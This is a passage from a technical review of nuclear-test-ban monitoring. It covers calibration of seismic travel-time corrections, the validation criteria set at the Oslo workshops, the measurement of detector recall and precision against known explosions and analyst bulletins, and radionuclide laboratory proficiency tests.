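| Soviet civil explosions | −3.91 s | −2.35 s | −0.51 s | −0.05 s |
| Lop Nor, China's test site | −2.52 s | −0.96 s | +0.85 s | +0.02 s |

Applying a single average correction to all the groups would reduce the error for two of them but make the error for Semipalatinsk four times as large. The arrivals from Lop Nor were all about 2.5 seconds early, but their residuals differed by only about 0.04 seconds, so an analyst who judged the travel-time table by that scatter would have thought it excellent.

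A correction also includes anything else that shifts the arrival time, such as a wrong clock at the station. NORSAR's *Research in regional seismic monitoring* (2000) describes the Eurobridge survey, in which geophysicists fired 29 shots in 1995 and 1996 along a 1,130-kilometre line from the Baltic to Ukraine. The shots revealed timing errors at several Scandinavian arrays, and considerable scatter remained after NORSAR allowed for them. If a station's average includes such an error, the correction becomes wrong once a technician repairs the clock. NORSAR suggested using the same comparison to check the clocks of monitoring stations continuously.

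### A correction for every source position

Seismologists can instead give each station a map of source-specific station corrections (SSSCs) for each type of wave. The locator reads the correction at the trial position of the source. Richards and colleagues used a grid with points one degree apart, or about 111 kilometres from north to south.

Few grid points have a known event close by, so the values in between have to come from interpolation. Richards and colleagues used kriging, a statistical method from mining that gives nearby measurements more weight than distant ones. They started from corrections predicted by a regional model and adjusted them towards the known events. If n known events lie at one place, the method reduces to two formulas:

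c = m + ρ w d

variance = σ² + τ² (1 − ρ² w), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here m is the model's correction at the point of interest, and d is the average amount by which the known events' arrivals differ from the model's prediction. σ is the scatter among arrivals from one place, and τ is the model's typical error from place to place. The correlation ρ is one at the site of the known events and falls towards zero with distance from it.

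Suppose that the model predicts no correction, the known arrivals are 2.4 seconds early, τ is 2 seconds and σ is 0.5.

| Distance from the known events | Correction from one event | Correction from ten events |
|---|---|---|
| At the same place (ρ = 1) | −2.26 ± 0.70 s | −2.39 ± 0.52 s |
| Some way off (ρ = 0.5) | −1.13 ± 1.82 s | −1.19 ± 1.80 s |
| Far away (ρ = 0) | 0 ± 2.06 s | 0 ± 2.06 s |

Nine more explosions at the same site make the correction there noticeably more certain but barely improve corrections elsewhere, so a few well-spread events help a network more than a long series at one test site.

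Kriging assumes that neighbouring events give similar corrections, and real data sometimes contradict this. In *Using Ground Truth Events for Travel Time Calibration*, Gitterman, Pinsky and colleagues started with 55 GT5 events to calibrate KEG, a station in Egypt, but could use only 18 because the other recordings were too noisy or the arrival times too far from what they expected. Even among the 18, corrections from the Gulf of Aqaba differed widely from the model's and from one another. Either the rock there changes over short distances or some of the readings or listed positions are inaccurate, and the corrections alone don't show which.

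### Predicting corrections from a model of the Earth

Much of the world has no known events, and a new station has recorded none. In both cases, seismologists have to predict the corrections from what they know about the rock. One approach divides a continent into regions, each with its own travel-time curve, and combines the curves according to how much of the path lies in each region. A wave would take 98.8 seconds to travel 800 kilometres if it covered half the distance at 8.0 kilometres per second in one region and half at 8.2 in another. Richards and colleagues used 25 such regions for Asia.

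The prototype IDC (PIDC) had already been using a single travel-time model for the Baltic region since 1997, as Yang, Bondár and colleagues (2001) report in *Source Specific Station Corrections for Regional Phases at Fennoscandian Stations*. The same group developed for Scandinavia the method of combining regions, then applied it to North America.

The more detailed Regional Seismic Travel Time model, RSTT, covers the globe with a mesh of points about one degree apart. Each point has a stack of layers for the crust. Below them, in the mantle, only two numbers describe the rock: the speed at the top and the rate at which it increases with depth. Myers and colleagues calculate the travel time of Pn as

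T = Σ dᵢ sᵢ + α + β + γ

The sum runs over short segments of the path along the top of the mantle, each with length dᵢ and slowness sᵢ, the inverse of speed. The terms α and β are the times the wave takes to travel down through the crust at the source and up through it at the station. The last term, γ, is negative because the wave saves time by dipping into deeper rock, where it travels faster. Its magnitude grows with the cube of the distance.

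The team adjusted these values until the predictions matched about 600,000 measured arrivals in Eurasia and North Africa as closely as possible. A computer can then use the model to calculate a travel time in about a millisecond, fast enough for routine processing. A data centre that relies on SSSCs instead has to store and maintain hundreds or thousands of separate maps, and retest each one whenever the underlying model changes.

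Known events are still used to check such models. Gitterman and colleagues compared corrections from a global model with those measured from GT5 events at eight stations, and counted a prediction as good if it was within one second. By their counts for the individual stations, the original model's predictions were good in 19 of 36 cases. Replacing the model's crust with a regional map raised the number to 32, but then adding newer data on crust thickness lowered it to 28, so adding detail does not always improve a model.

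### Locating many events together

Seismologists can also estimate the corrections and the locations in one calculation, using a cluster of events that share nearly the same correction at each station. The arrival time of event j at station i is then

tᵢⱼ = t₀ⱼ + Tᵢⱼ + cᵢ + reading error

and a computer solves for all the positions, origin times and corrections at once. The method is called joint hypocentre determination. It gives good relative positions, but one could move the whole group a few kilometres east, change every cᵢ to match, and fit the data almost as well. Fixing one event at its known position removes most of that freedom.

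Trabant, Thurber and Leith (2002), in *Ground truth seismic events and location capability at Degelen mountain, Kazakhstan*, tried this on old Soviet nuclear tests. They knew some of the positions and estimated others from maps of the tunnels. Nearby explosions produce similar signals, so they could measure the difference in arrival time precisely by sliding one recording along another until the two matched. When they used all their digital data, the computed positions were off by 2 kilometres on average.

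They then tried a more realistic case, with seven explosions, the position of one held fixed, and only stations within 40° (about 4,400 kilometres). The average error rose to 7.4 kilometres. For every explosion with more than three observations, a search circle of 1,000 square kilometres around the computed position would have included the true one. But the method needs a known explosion a few kilometres away, so it is most useful at old test sites, and a State trying to hide a test might well choose somewhere else.

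### The Oslo workshops

Seismologists had discussed regional corrections for decades, but when the first workshop opened in Oslo on 12 January 1999, nobody had tried to use them in routine global processing. Frode Ringdal chaired the workshop, which forty experts from nine countries and the commission's secretariat attended. The commission's working group on verification had already encouraged States to supply calibration data. The participants again asked States to send any data they had on North America, Eurasia and Australia as early as possible.

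The experts wanted the exact locations, depths and times of past nuclear and large chemical explosions, and similar details of earthquakes that national networks had located well. They also asked for travel-time models and geological maps. NORSAR's *Recommendations for Seismic Event Location Calibration Development* (1999) lists what the PIDC already had. Its explosion database contained all 2,041 nuclear explosions then known from 1945 to 1998. A ground-truth database held events graded GT0, GT2, GT10 and GT25, and the workshop proposed adding GT5. Analysts had made a third collection, the Calibration Event Bulletin, by re-examining well-recorded events from the centre's bulletin.

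The workshop aimed for error ellipses of 1,000 square kilometres or less for well-recorded events, to match the largest inspection area. The experts did not expect to reach this target everywhere with existing data. They saw calibration explosions as the only further source of information for regions where existing data fell short.

Anyone who wanted to change the PIDC's processing had to submit a proposal to a board of its senior staff, with the expected benefits, the risks and the results of tests. The workshop recommended the same arrangement for Vienna and agreed on what new corrections should achieve when applied to known events:

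- The median mislocation falls significantly, and most events improve by at least 20%.
- The median error ellipse shrinks, and most ellipses shrink by at least 20%.
- The share of ellipses that contain the true epicentre stays the same or rises.
- The residuals are no larger than before.

The corrections also had to run on live data for more than a week. Test events had to differ from those used to derive the corrections, and fewer than half of them could be historical events recorded only by substitutes for the network's own stations.

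Sixty-six experts from twelve countries took part in the fourth workshop, in April 2002. By then the IDC was using corrections for stations in north-western Eurasia and North America. NORSAR's *Seismic Event Location Calibration* (2002) describes validation as far more complex and time-consuming than the experts had expected. They revised the criteria so that proposals would also report how many event locations got worse, and by how much. Ellipse sizes now had to allow for the uncertainty in the "true" location, since a GT5 event's recorded location can fall outside an ellipse that contains its actual location. The experts also regretted that so few people from Africa and other under-represented regions took part, which meant less data from places with few known events.

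### A test on 156 explosions

Richards and colleagues sent their proposal to the PIDC's board in May 2002. They wanted to install corrections for 14 stations in Asia, which would take less than a day. To test the method, they relocated 156 Soviet nuclear explosions from 2,626 Pn arrivals at 93 stations, first with the standard table, then with corrections from the 25-region model, and finally with both those corrections and kriging.

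| Oslo criterion | Standard table | Regional model | Model and known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median mislocation | 12.2 km | 9.5 km | 2.7 km |
| Events improved | – | 63% | 93% |
| Events improved by over 20% | – | 53% | 89% |
| Median area of 90% ellipse | 1,596 km² | 450 km² | 196 km² |
| Ellipses smaller by over 20% | – | 100% | 97% |
| Ellipses containing the true epicentre | 97% | 94% | 100% |

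The regional model alone made the location worse for 57 of the 156 explosions, 37 of them by more than 20%. This seems normal for a model without local data. *Regional Travel-Time Uncertainty and Seismic Location Improvement* tested a three-dimensional model of western Eurasia and North Africa, which improved the locations of 134 of 196 events, or 68%. The average mislocation fell from 24.9 to 17.7 kilometres.

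Strictly, the regional model also failed one criterion, because coverage fell from 97% to 94%. Richards and colleagues argued that 94% was still above the intended 90%. Their argument is reasonable, because a 90% ellipse that contains the true location 97% of the time is too large, and a rule that never lets coverage fall would keep it too large.

The test was easier than real monitoring. The explosions were large enough to give clear signals and averaged about 17 arrivals each, whereas a small event might have three or four. A smaller test with 18 explosions and a sparse set of the network's own stations gave comparable improvements, but NORSAR's 2002 report advised caution in extending the results to smaller events.

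### Why the test events must be new

A correction based on a single event can make predictions worse. Suppose the standard travel-time table is exactly right for some path, and analysts read arrival times with a typical error of 0.5 seconds. A seismologist finds a residual of 0.6 seconds for one known event and uses it as the correction. If the seismologist tests the correction on the same event, it looks perfect because the residual is now zero. But for the next event, the prediction contains the old reading error and the observation contains a new one, so the typical residual is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds without the correction.

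A correction from a single event helps only if the table's true error on that path is larger than the typical reading error. Otherwise, it can add more error than it removes. Something like this happened at the Dead Sea, where correcting each station separately using one shot more than doubled the location error of the other shot.

In *Location Calibration of Kazakhstan Based on DTRA (U.S.)-NNC (RoK) Joint Experiments (1997-1999)*, Jih and Wagner (2000) fitted travel-time curves to only five chemical explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site and used the curves to build a model of the crust. When they relocated the same five explosions, the average location error was 2.8 kilometres, compared with 8.1 for the standard table, but they acknowledged that the model still needed a test with independent events.

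They also tried a model that other seismologists used for a mining region in south-western Siberia, and it placed the five shots within 3.4 kilometres on average. If that model was built without data from these shots, most of the improvement probably came from real differences between the region's rock and the global average. The Siberian model's depth estimates were poor, however, with an average error of 12 kilometres for charges at most 550 metres down.

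Richards and colleagues left out each of their 156 explosions in turn, recomputed the kriged corrections from the other 155, and relocated the missing one, so that no explosion contributed to its own correction. But the set included repeated tests at Semipalatinsk, so when one of them was left out, its neighbours still supplied a correction for nearly the same path. The figure of 2.7 kilometres therefore applies to a new explosion near earlier ones. For an explosion far from any known event, Richards and colleagues expected results like those of the regional model alone, which had a median error of 9.5 kilometres. Leaving out a whole test site at a time would have tested that case directly.

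The kriged residuals at Borovoye, whose averages are all within 0.05 seconds of zero, need similar caution. The memo mentions leaving events out only for the location tests, so the residuals may be small partly because the corrections were checked against the same data used to make them.

### When ellipses shrink faster than errors

A seismologist can make every ellipse smaller without improving a single location, simply by assuming a smaller σ(model). Suppose the true location errors are k times as large as the program assumes and follow a normal distribution. The share of 90% ellipses that contain the true epicentre is then

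coverage = 1 − 0.1^(1/k²)

If k is 1.5, coverage drops from 90% to 64%. If k is 2, it is 44%, and most of the ellipses miss.

This happened at Degelen. The relocation that reduced the average error to 2 kilometres also produced 95% ellipses with an average area of 6.6 square kilometres, equal to that of a circle with a radius of 1.4 kilometres. Trabant and colleagues found that only 5 of the 18 ellipses covered the explosion's known or estimated position, when about 17 should have. By the same reasoning as above, the true errors were about three times as large as the program calculated. One likely reason is that the very precise arrival times made the ellipses smaller without reducing the errors caused by the remaining differences in rock from one tunnel to the next. The locations were among the best ever obtained from distant stations, but inspectors who searched only inside the ellipses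 would usually have missed the explosion site.

The same comparison explains the changes in coverage in the Asian test. An ellipse's width is proportional to the square root of its area, so the typical ellipse became 47% narrower with the regional model. The median mislocation fell by only 22%, so coverage went down. With kriging, the ellipses became 65% narrower and the median mislocation fell by 78%, so coverage went up.

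Coverage of 100% means the ellipses could have been smaller still. If they had been the right size, about 140 of the 156 explosions would have fallen inside them, and all 156 would hardly ever do so by chance. Richards and colleagues deliberately set the expected error of their regional model at the upper limit of earlier estimates, which probably explains some of the excess coverage.

In North America the margin was thinner. In *Path-Dependent Regional Phase Travel-Time Corrections for the International Monitoring System*, Yang, Bondár and colleagues developed corrections for 22 stations and tested them on 51 events whose locations were known to within 10 kilometres. For events known to within 2 kilometres, the median location improved by 5 kilometres and the median ellipse shrank from 2,550 to 910 square kilometres, just under the target of 1,000. But Yang and colleagues warned that they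 might have somewhat underestimated their model's errors. An ellipse's area grows with the square of the assumed errors, so raising those by 5% would bring the median to about 1,000 square kilometres. The PIDC began using the corrections in March 2000.

They also found that events whose locations were known only to within 10 kilometres were of little use for testing, because a 5-kilometre improvement is hard to see when the true position is that uncertain.

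Ellipses that are too small affect event screening as well as inspections. Participants at the 1999 workshop heard that the PIDC's 90% ellipses contained the true locations less than 90% of the time. The experts who designed the rules for screening out natural events had therefore allowed for extra error, which made location and depth less useful for telling earthquakes from possible explosions.

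### RSTT and the corrections in use

For RSTT, Myers and colleagues set aside a random tenth of their data before fitting the model. They then relocated test events whose locations were known to within 5 kilometres, using 16 Pn arrivals for each. The location error fell from 17.3 kilometres with a standard model to 9.3 with RSTT, and the median area of the error ellipse fell from 3,070 to 994 square kilometres. With RSTT, 51% of the ellipses were smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with none under the standard model.

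The model has since expanded to cover the globe and include slower waves as well as Pn. Begnaud, Myers and Young report in *Updates to the Regional Seismic Travel Time (RSTT) Tomography Model* that the expanded model locates events better than both the standard table and the IDC's existing corrections. Over 1,779 test events with at least three arrivals at regional distances, the median mislocation was 22.1 kilometres with the table, 18.9 with the IDC's corrections and 15.3 with RSTT.

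Much of RSTT's advantage comes from its wider geographic coverage. Only about a third of the network's seismic stations had SSSCs, all of them in the northern hemisphere, so the IDC's corrections could not improve locations for events in the south. RSTT reduced the median error there from 42.0 to 30.2 kilometres, but the typical event would still fall well outside a search circle centred on the computed point. Locations that also use arrivals from more distant stations should be more accurate.

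These test events were a random 30% of those with enough recordings, so many had close neighbours among the events used for fitting. The same joint relocation also produced the "true" positions of both the test events and the fitted events. The test therefore probably overstates RSTT's accuracy a little, particularly in regions with many earthquakes.

The results for Pg, a wave that travels through the crust, point to a different bias. Pg often emerges so gradually from the noise that an analyst can't mark its start with confidence. On the 62 events with enough Pg arrivals, the standard table did best, at 15.8 kilometres, followed by RSTT at 17.5 and the IDC's corrections at 44.1. The table may have done best because analysts look for a faint Pg where the table predicts it. Their readings would then agree with the table even where it is wrong, and a better model would seem to perform worse.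 Known event positions cannot remove this bias from the arrival times, so someone would have to read the Pg arrivals again without seeing the prediction.

The updated model also estimates uncertainty in a new way. Earlier versions assigned the same expected error to every path of a given length. Begnaud and colleagues use events left out of the fit to estimate a systematic and a random error for each part of the mesh, then add these up along the path. They assign a larger error where no test data exist, so an event's error ellipse is wider if its waves crossed those areas.

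The IDC tested RSTT region by region before adopting it. In *Ground Truth Events in Mongolia (2011-2012)*, Khukhuudei, Demberei and colleagues (2013) gathered travel times from 15 events in Mongolia, where a small explosion might register at only a few stations. Some of the locations improved with RSTT's corrections. The researchers took this as support for using the model in parts of Eurasia, but a modest improvement is hard to distinguish from luck with so few events.

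## Measuring what automatic processing detects and misses

Corrected travel times can improve an event's location only if the automatic processing has found the event in the first place. Two numbers describe how well it does this. Recall is the share of real events that the software lists, and precision is the share of listed events that are real:

recall = true detections / all real events

precision = true detections / (true detections + false alarms)

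If 100 events occur in a day and the software lists 120, of which 80 are real, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so judging the software requires both numbers.

Seismologists can measure recall with a list of known events. If a mining company reports 12 blasts and the software listed 10 of them, its recall for those blasts is 83%. The software may also have listed 500 events that the company did not report. Most of them are probably earthquakes or blasts at other mines, and some are chance combinations of noise. The company's list is not enough to calculate precision, because someone would have to find out what each of the 500 was.

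Measured recall also depends on how the known events got onto the list. The International Seismological Centre's ground-truth list omits earthquakes that no station beyond about 220 kilometres recorded, so recall measured on it would be too high. A calibration explosion avoids this problem because its organisers know about it whether or not any station detects it.

### How many shots are enough

If the software misses a share p of all shots, and the shots are independent, it detects n shots in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

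p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten detections in ten shots therefore leave a miss rate of up to 26%.

| Shots | Missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The three Omega shots were too few to show much about the network's recall. The network detected all six North Korean tests, but even that record is compatible with missing more than a third of such explosions. To show that it detects at least 95% of them, organisers would need 59 shots with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

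These figures are optimistic if the shots share conditions that affect detection. Ten shots fired on one calm afternoon, for example, have the same background noise and may provide little more information than one shot. The figures also apply only to explosions of similar size in the same place.

### Explosions that repeat at one place

No one will fire 59 calibration shots at every site of interest, but there are far more of the repeated explosions used for infrasound. *A Ground Truth Database of Seismo-Acoustic Events in Northern Europe* (Gibbons and Kværna, 2013) reports many hundreds at Hukkakero, the Finnish army's ammunition site. Three hundred detections without a miss would put an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate there.

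NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2009) describes one year's series, in which the army set off 36 explosions of about 20 tonnes each between 13 August and 11 September 2008. The explosions took place at a point 178 kilometres from ARCES, a seismic array in northern Norway. NORSAR detected all of them, with practically no false alarms, using a correlation detector, which continuously compares new data with the recording of an earlier explosion. The IDC is preparing software that compares new events with historical ones in the same way, according to CTBTO (2026).

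The seismic result may be partly circular. NORSAR took the firing times from the seismic signals, and if the count of 36 also came from them, any explosion the detector missed would be missing from the list too. The schedule makes this less of a concern, because there was at least one explosion on each of the 30 days, nearly always within two seconds of a whole minute. The list could therefore be missing only a second explosion on the same day.

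The list is a fairer test for sound, because it was drawn from seismic waves, independently of the sound recordings. That summer, ARCES had three microbarographs (sensitive pressure gauges) among its seismometers. NORSAR found sound on the microbarographs after all 36 explosions, which puts an upper limit of 8% on the miss rate. Seismometers also respond to loud sound, and they recorded it after 35 of the 36 explosions, for an upper limit of 12.5%. They missed it once, when waves from an unrelated event were shaking the array. For both instruments, NORSAR knew when and from which direction to expect the sound, the same advantage as in the search for the Dead Sea shot at GERESS.

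Even when an explosion is known to have happened, there may be no signal to find. After 11 of the explosions, the microbarographs clearly recorded a second group of sound waves that had travelled much higher in the atmosphere. For the other 25, NORSAR could not tell whether no such waves had reached the array or wind noise had hidden them, because local planning rules had kept it from installing proper wind shielding. The detector's recall for these waves is therefore unknown, even though the time and place of every explosion are known.

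Repeated explosions also make up for the shortage of events only for one path and one kind of source. Correlation works less well even at some quarries, where engineers fire many charges in quick succession and the pattern changes from blast to blast. For two mines on Russia's Kola Peninsula, Gibbons and Kværna had to use another method, which identifies blasts by how their waves cross a seismic array.

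### When an analyst writes the answers

A third option, after purpose-made and repeated explosions, is to run the software on old recordings and compare its list of events with one an analyst compiled from the same data. This covers every kind of event the stations recorded and lets researchers estimate precision as well as recall. But if the software detects a real event that the analyst overlooked, the detection counts as a false alarm.

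This can change the result completely. In *Global and Local Scale High-Resolution Seismic Event Catalogs for Algorithm Development*, Young, Linville and colleagues tested PEDAL, a program that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States wrote to outperform Global Association, the IDC's program for grouping signals into events. They ran both programs on the same two weeks of IMS data from May 2010 and compared the results with each of three analyst lists.

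| Analyst list | How the analysts made it | PEDAL compared with Global Association |
|---|---|---|
| Late Event Bulletin | The IDC's routine work | About 100 fewer missed events, about 30 fewer false ones |
| Augmented bulletin | No time limit, at least three stations per event | Better than before, but many "false" events still proved real |
| Unconstrained bulletin | Every event the analyst was sure of and could locate, even from one station | About 250 fewer missed events, about 350 fewer false ones |

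Neither program's output changed between the rows. The analyst's list grew from 1,494 events to 11,378 when the analyst had the time and freedom to look for more. In a similar exercise with two weeks of data from Utah, the list grew from 147 events to 7,889, most of them small events caused by coal mining.

Sandia had an interest in the outcome, since it had written one of the programs and paid for the new lists. It gave the analyst the IDC's bulletin and a separate correlation search to start from, rather than PEDAL's output, which makes it less likely that the final list favoured PEDAL. Even so, judged against the IDC's bulletin alone, PEDAL would have seemed only slightly better than the existing program at avoiding false events.

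Analysts are also least reliable in the conditions where detectors most need testing. *A Comparative Study of Automated Infrasound Detectors* (Park, Hayward and colleagues, 2015) compared two detectors with five analysts on four hours of recordings from an array in South Korea. The air was nearly still for the first two hours, and then the wind rose to about 3 metres per second. The detectors' average chance of finding a signal fell from about 40% to about 23%, but the analysts also marked fewer signals in the windy hours. If the wind hid signals from both detectors and analysts, those signals were missing from the reference list, and the detectors' true recall fell further than measured.

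### Two detectors and 40 invented signals

Sandia National Laboratories' *Utilizing the Dynamic Networks Data Processing and Analysis Experiment (DNE18)* (2021) combines an analyst's list with signals the researchers made. In the 2018 experiment, four US national laboratories processed the same three months of old recordings from the western United States. The part reported in this paper compared two infrasound detectors at six four-microphone arrays in Utah.

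Both detectors look for waves that cross an array consistently. InfraPy, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, divides the power of the combined signal by the power left over at the individual microphones. Steady sounds such as machinery also raise this ratio, so the program keeps measuring its usual level and requires a signal to exceed it. Bloodhound, from Sandia, also tests whether the direction of the sound stays constant over time. Over the three months, InfraPy made 41,406 detections and Bloodhound made 82,412. These totals don't show whether Bloodhound found more real signals or more noise.

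An analyst therefore went through two hours of data from 5 January 2011, one starting at midnight and one at ten in the morning. A detection counted as correct if its direction was within 5° of the analyst's and their 30-second time windows overlapped. The midnight hour had few signals. At one array Bloodhound made 30 detections, while InfraPy and the analyst each made one, so Bloodhound's precision there was 3%. The morning hour had more signals. The figures below are simple averages over the six arrays.

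| Signals counted as real, morning hour | InfraPy recall | InfraPy precision | Bloodhound recall | Bloodhound precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the analyst marked | 46% | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Those, plus any that both detectors found | 63% | 81% | 66% | 68% |

On the analyst's list, Bloodhound found more of the signals and InfraPy raised fewer false alarms. Both detectors had also picked up many faint signals that the analyst had not marked. The researchers suspected that these were real, so they recalculated the figures with such signals included, which gave the second row. (The averages in their own text are slightly higher.)

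This rule was bound to raise both detectors' scores. A signal that both found adds one to each detector's correct detections, removes one false alarm from each, and can never count as a miss for either. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that the extra signals were real. Some probably were, since an analyst can easily overlook a signal barely above the noise. But the two programs use the same microphones and similar calculations, so a factory or a busy road could trigger both.

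The researchers built an artificial day of data with 40 known signals, 31 lasting 10 to 30 seconds and nine lasting 60 to 90 seconds. They chose each signal's strength, frequency and direction, then added random noise at four levels. They also tried a looser threshold for Bloodhound, because the same nominal setting was stricter in that program.

| Noise added (pascals) | InfraPy recall | Bloodhound recall, same threshold | Bloodhound recall, looser threshold |
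|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% | 62.5% |

InfraPy now had the higher recall, whereas Bloodhound had scored higher against the analyst's list, so the researchers suspected that some of Bloodhound's many detections in the real data were persistent noise. The test also showed that both detectors wrongly merged short signals into one long detection when they arrived within 60 seconds of each other from the same direction. An analyst's list would be unlikely to reveal this error, because the analyst might merge the signals too, and nobody would know the true number. The IDC's reviewed bulletin contains a similar error, listing the three explosions at Sayarim in May 2019 as a single event.

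On the artificial day, Bloodhound raised no false alarms, and InfraPy's precision fell only to 97%, at the highest noise level. This is weak evidence about real stations, because the researchers generated the noise separately for each microphone. Real surf, traffic and wind turbines send sound across the whole array, the kind of noise most likely to fool these detectors. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial data favoured a detector like InfraPy. Earlier studies had also tuned InfraPy's settings for Utah, while nobody had rigorously tuned Bloodhound's. The test is therefore stronger evidence of which signals each program misses than of which program is better.

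### Known signals in real noise

Researchers can make such a test more realistic by adding known signals to noise recorded at a station. Park and colleagues describe an effort by several institutions to build a data set from real signals and real noise, as a compromise between using synthetic data and relying on an analyst's judgement.

The signals can come from a calibration explosion. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so dividing the amplitude of a magnitude 4 explosion's recording by ten imitates a magnitude 3 explosion. A seismologist could weaken the recording of the largest Dead Sea shot, add it to a thousand randomly chosen stretches of noise from the same station, and count how often the detector finds it. This would measure recall precisely in that station's noise. But all thousand copies would come from one explosion on one path, and a real explosion of the smaller size would produce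 relatively more high-frequency waves than the copies. The noise may also contain unknown events, so extra detections would still be hard to judge.

The CTBTO has used this approach for radioactivity. *Performance of UniSampo-Shaman with gamma-ray spectra containing known traces of fission products* (Aarnio, Ala-Heikkilä and Hakulinen, 2008) describes a test of the whole monitoring system in June 2005. Radionuclide stations measure the energies of gamma rays from an air filter, and each radioactive substance produces peaks at its own energies. The organisers took 100 real measurements and added artificial peaks of known size for substances that a nuclear explosion would release. Because the measurements were real, the background was as messy as in normal operation. Aarnio and colleagues judged their own automatic software very satisfactory on these measurements.

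### Machine learning and the analysts' bulletin

The quality of the reference list matters even more for machine learning, because developers may use the same kind of list to train a program and to score it. A program trained on analysts' bulletins can learn to miss the events that analysts tend to overlook. If it finds an event they missed, that detection is scored as an error.

The CTBTO reports that in 2025 the States' working group on verification approved a plan to replace Global Association's output with NET-VISA's as the list from which IDC analysts start. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, 2025) describes the program as a physics-based probability model with a search procedure. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections across the network.

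The approved version uses what CTBTO calls long-term priors. A prior is the probability a model assigns to something before processing new data. For example, the prior for an earthquake would be higher in Japan than in Finland. These priors can help with ordinary earthquakes, which make up most of a bulletin. But unless the program's designers have allowed for it, the priors could also make the program require more evidence to accept an explosion in a quiet region. High average recall on an analysts' bulletin would not reveal this problem, because very few of its events are explosions in quiet regions.

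The change also makes the bulletin a weaker test of NET-VISA. Analysts who start from NET-VISA's list are likely to keep some of its doubtful events and overlook some events it missed, so comparing NET-VISA with the finished bulletin would make the program look better than it is. The IDC could avoid this by having a separate team analyse some days without seeing the program's output.

The IDC has already used a separate team to check its analysts. For an exercise in September 2024, an experienced team prepared a baseline bulletin, and the organisers compared it with three randomly selected bulletins from the IDC's normal production (Saragiotis, 2025). They counted matched, missed and extra events and measured how far the error ellipses overlapped. This shows how consistent the analysts are, but if both teams overlook the same kind of event, the comparison won't count that as an error.

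Known explosions would reveal that kind of mistake, but there are too few to replace the analysts' lists. Even if NET-VISA found all six North Korean tests, the three Omega shots and the three Dead Sea shots in old recordings, its miss rate could still be as high as 22%. Analysts' lists are good enough for comparing versions of a program on thousands of ordinary events. The explosions are more useful as a separate check, provided the developers keep them out of the program's training data.

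### Laboratory samples with known contents

Each year, laboratories that analyse radioactive samples for the network receive test samples whose full contents the organisers know. The laboratories have to report which radioactive substances the samples contain and how much of each. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories are certified to analyse particles from air filters, and five of these are also certified to analyse radioactive gases, according to *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues.

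Gohla, Inoue and colleagues, in *Status and results of Xenon Proficiency Test Exercises*, explain how the organisers graded four trial rounds in 2017 and 2018. The samples contained forms of xenon, a gas that can leak out of an underground nuclear explosion. To earn an A, a laboratory had to find every form that was present and report none that was absent. Each amount had to be within 20% of the true value, and the laboratory's stated uncertainties had to be reasonable. The organisers checked the last point partly with the zeta score:

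ζ = (reported value − true value) / √(u² + v²)

Here u is the uncertainty the laboratory states and v is the uncertainty of the reference value. A laboratory passes if its score is between −3 and 3. Suppose the reference value is 100 units, with an uncertainty of 3, and a laboratory reports 112. If it states an uncertainty of 4, its score is 2.4 and it passes. If it states an uncertainty of 2, the same answer scores 3.3 and it fails. The score penalises overconfidence, much as counting how many error ellipses contain the true epicentre does.

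In the second round of 2018, the six laboratories from the monitoring network submitted eight sets of results, and all eight earned an A. Laboratories from outside the network submitted four sets, which earned three Bs and an F. The outside results are useful because they show the test distinguishes good work from bad. If every set had earned an A, the samples might have been too easy.

The organisers can also count false positives, which seismologists cannot do with a list of known explosions. A laboratory produces a false positive if it reports a form of xenon that nobody put into the sample, perhaps because gas from an earlier sample remained in its equipment. The network's laboratories made no such errors in the four rounds and missed nothing that was present. For particles, Rozmaric and colleagues report that 95% of all results over the past ten years passed.

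No one can prepare a fresh sample from an atmospheric nuclear test, so the organisers have also simulated one. *Proficiency test for gamma spectroscopic analysis with a simulated fission product reference* (Karhu, De Geer and colleagues, 2006) describes a test that used a computer-generated gamma-ray measurement, based on an old analysis of real weapons debris.

Results are much harder to interpret when no one knows the right answer. The network regularly sends used filters from its stations to the laboratories for a second measurement. In *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*, Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues found that for one category of unusual samples, 53.3% of the results agreed with the laboratory's, 13.3% were questionable and 33.3% disagreed. These percentages could come from as few as 15 results. They also don't show whether the station or the laboratory was wrong when the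 two disagreed.

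## When a calibration does not carry over to another site or kind of explosion

A laboratory that measures a test sample correctly will probably also do well with a real filter containing the same substances. Seismologists are less sure of their yield estimates for underground explosions, because most of the explosions whose yields they know took place at a few test sites, and the same yield can produce much stronger waves at one site than at another. In the 1980s, this difference was central to an argument over whether the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty.

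### From ground motion to yield

Analysts first calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb, from the P wave at each distant station:

mb = log(A/T) + B

A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is the period of the wave, and B corrects for the distance the wave has travelled. The logarithm is to base 10, so multiplying the amplitude by ten adds one unit to the magnitude. Analysts average the values from many stations.

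An event's magnitude depends partly on the region and on the station that recorded it. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) notes that the original scale for local earthquakes used a distance curve drawn from southern Californian recordings, so it applies only there. Two stations can also give different magnitudes for the same event. *A Study of Small Magnitude Seismic Events During 1961–1989* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 2001) reports that magnitudes from the Hagfors observatory in Sweden were on average about 0.6 to 0.8 units higher than NORSAR's.

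For explosions of known yield in similar rock, magnitude rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the yield. The same three seismologists, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each of the main American and Soviet test sites, with the yield W in kilotons:

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log W

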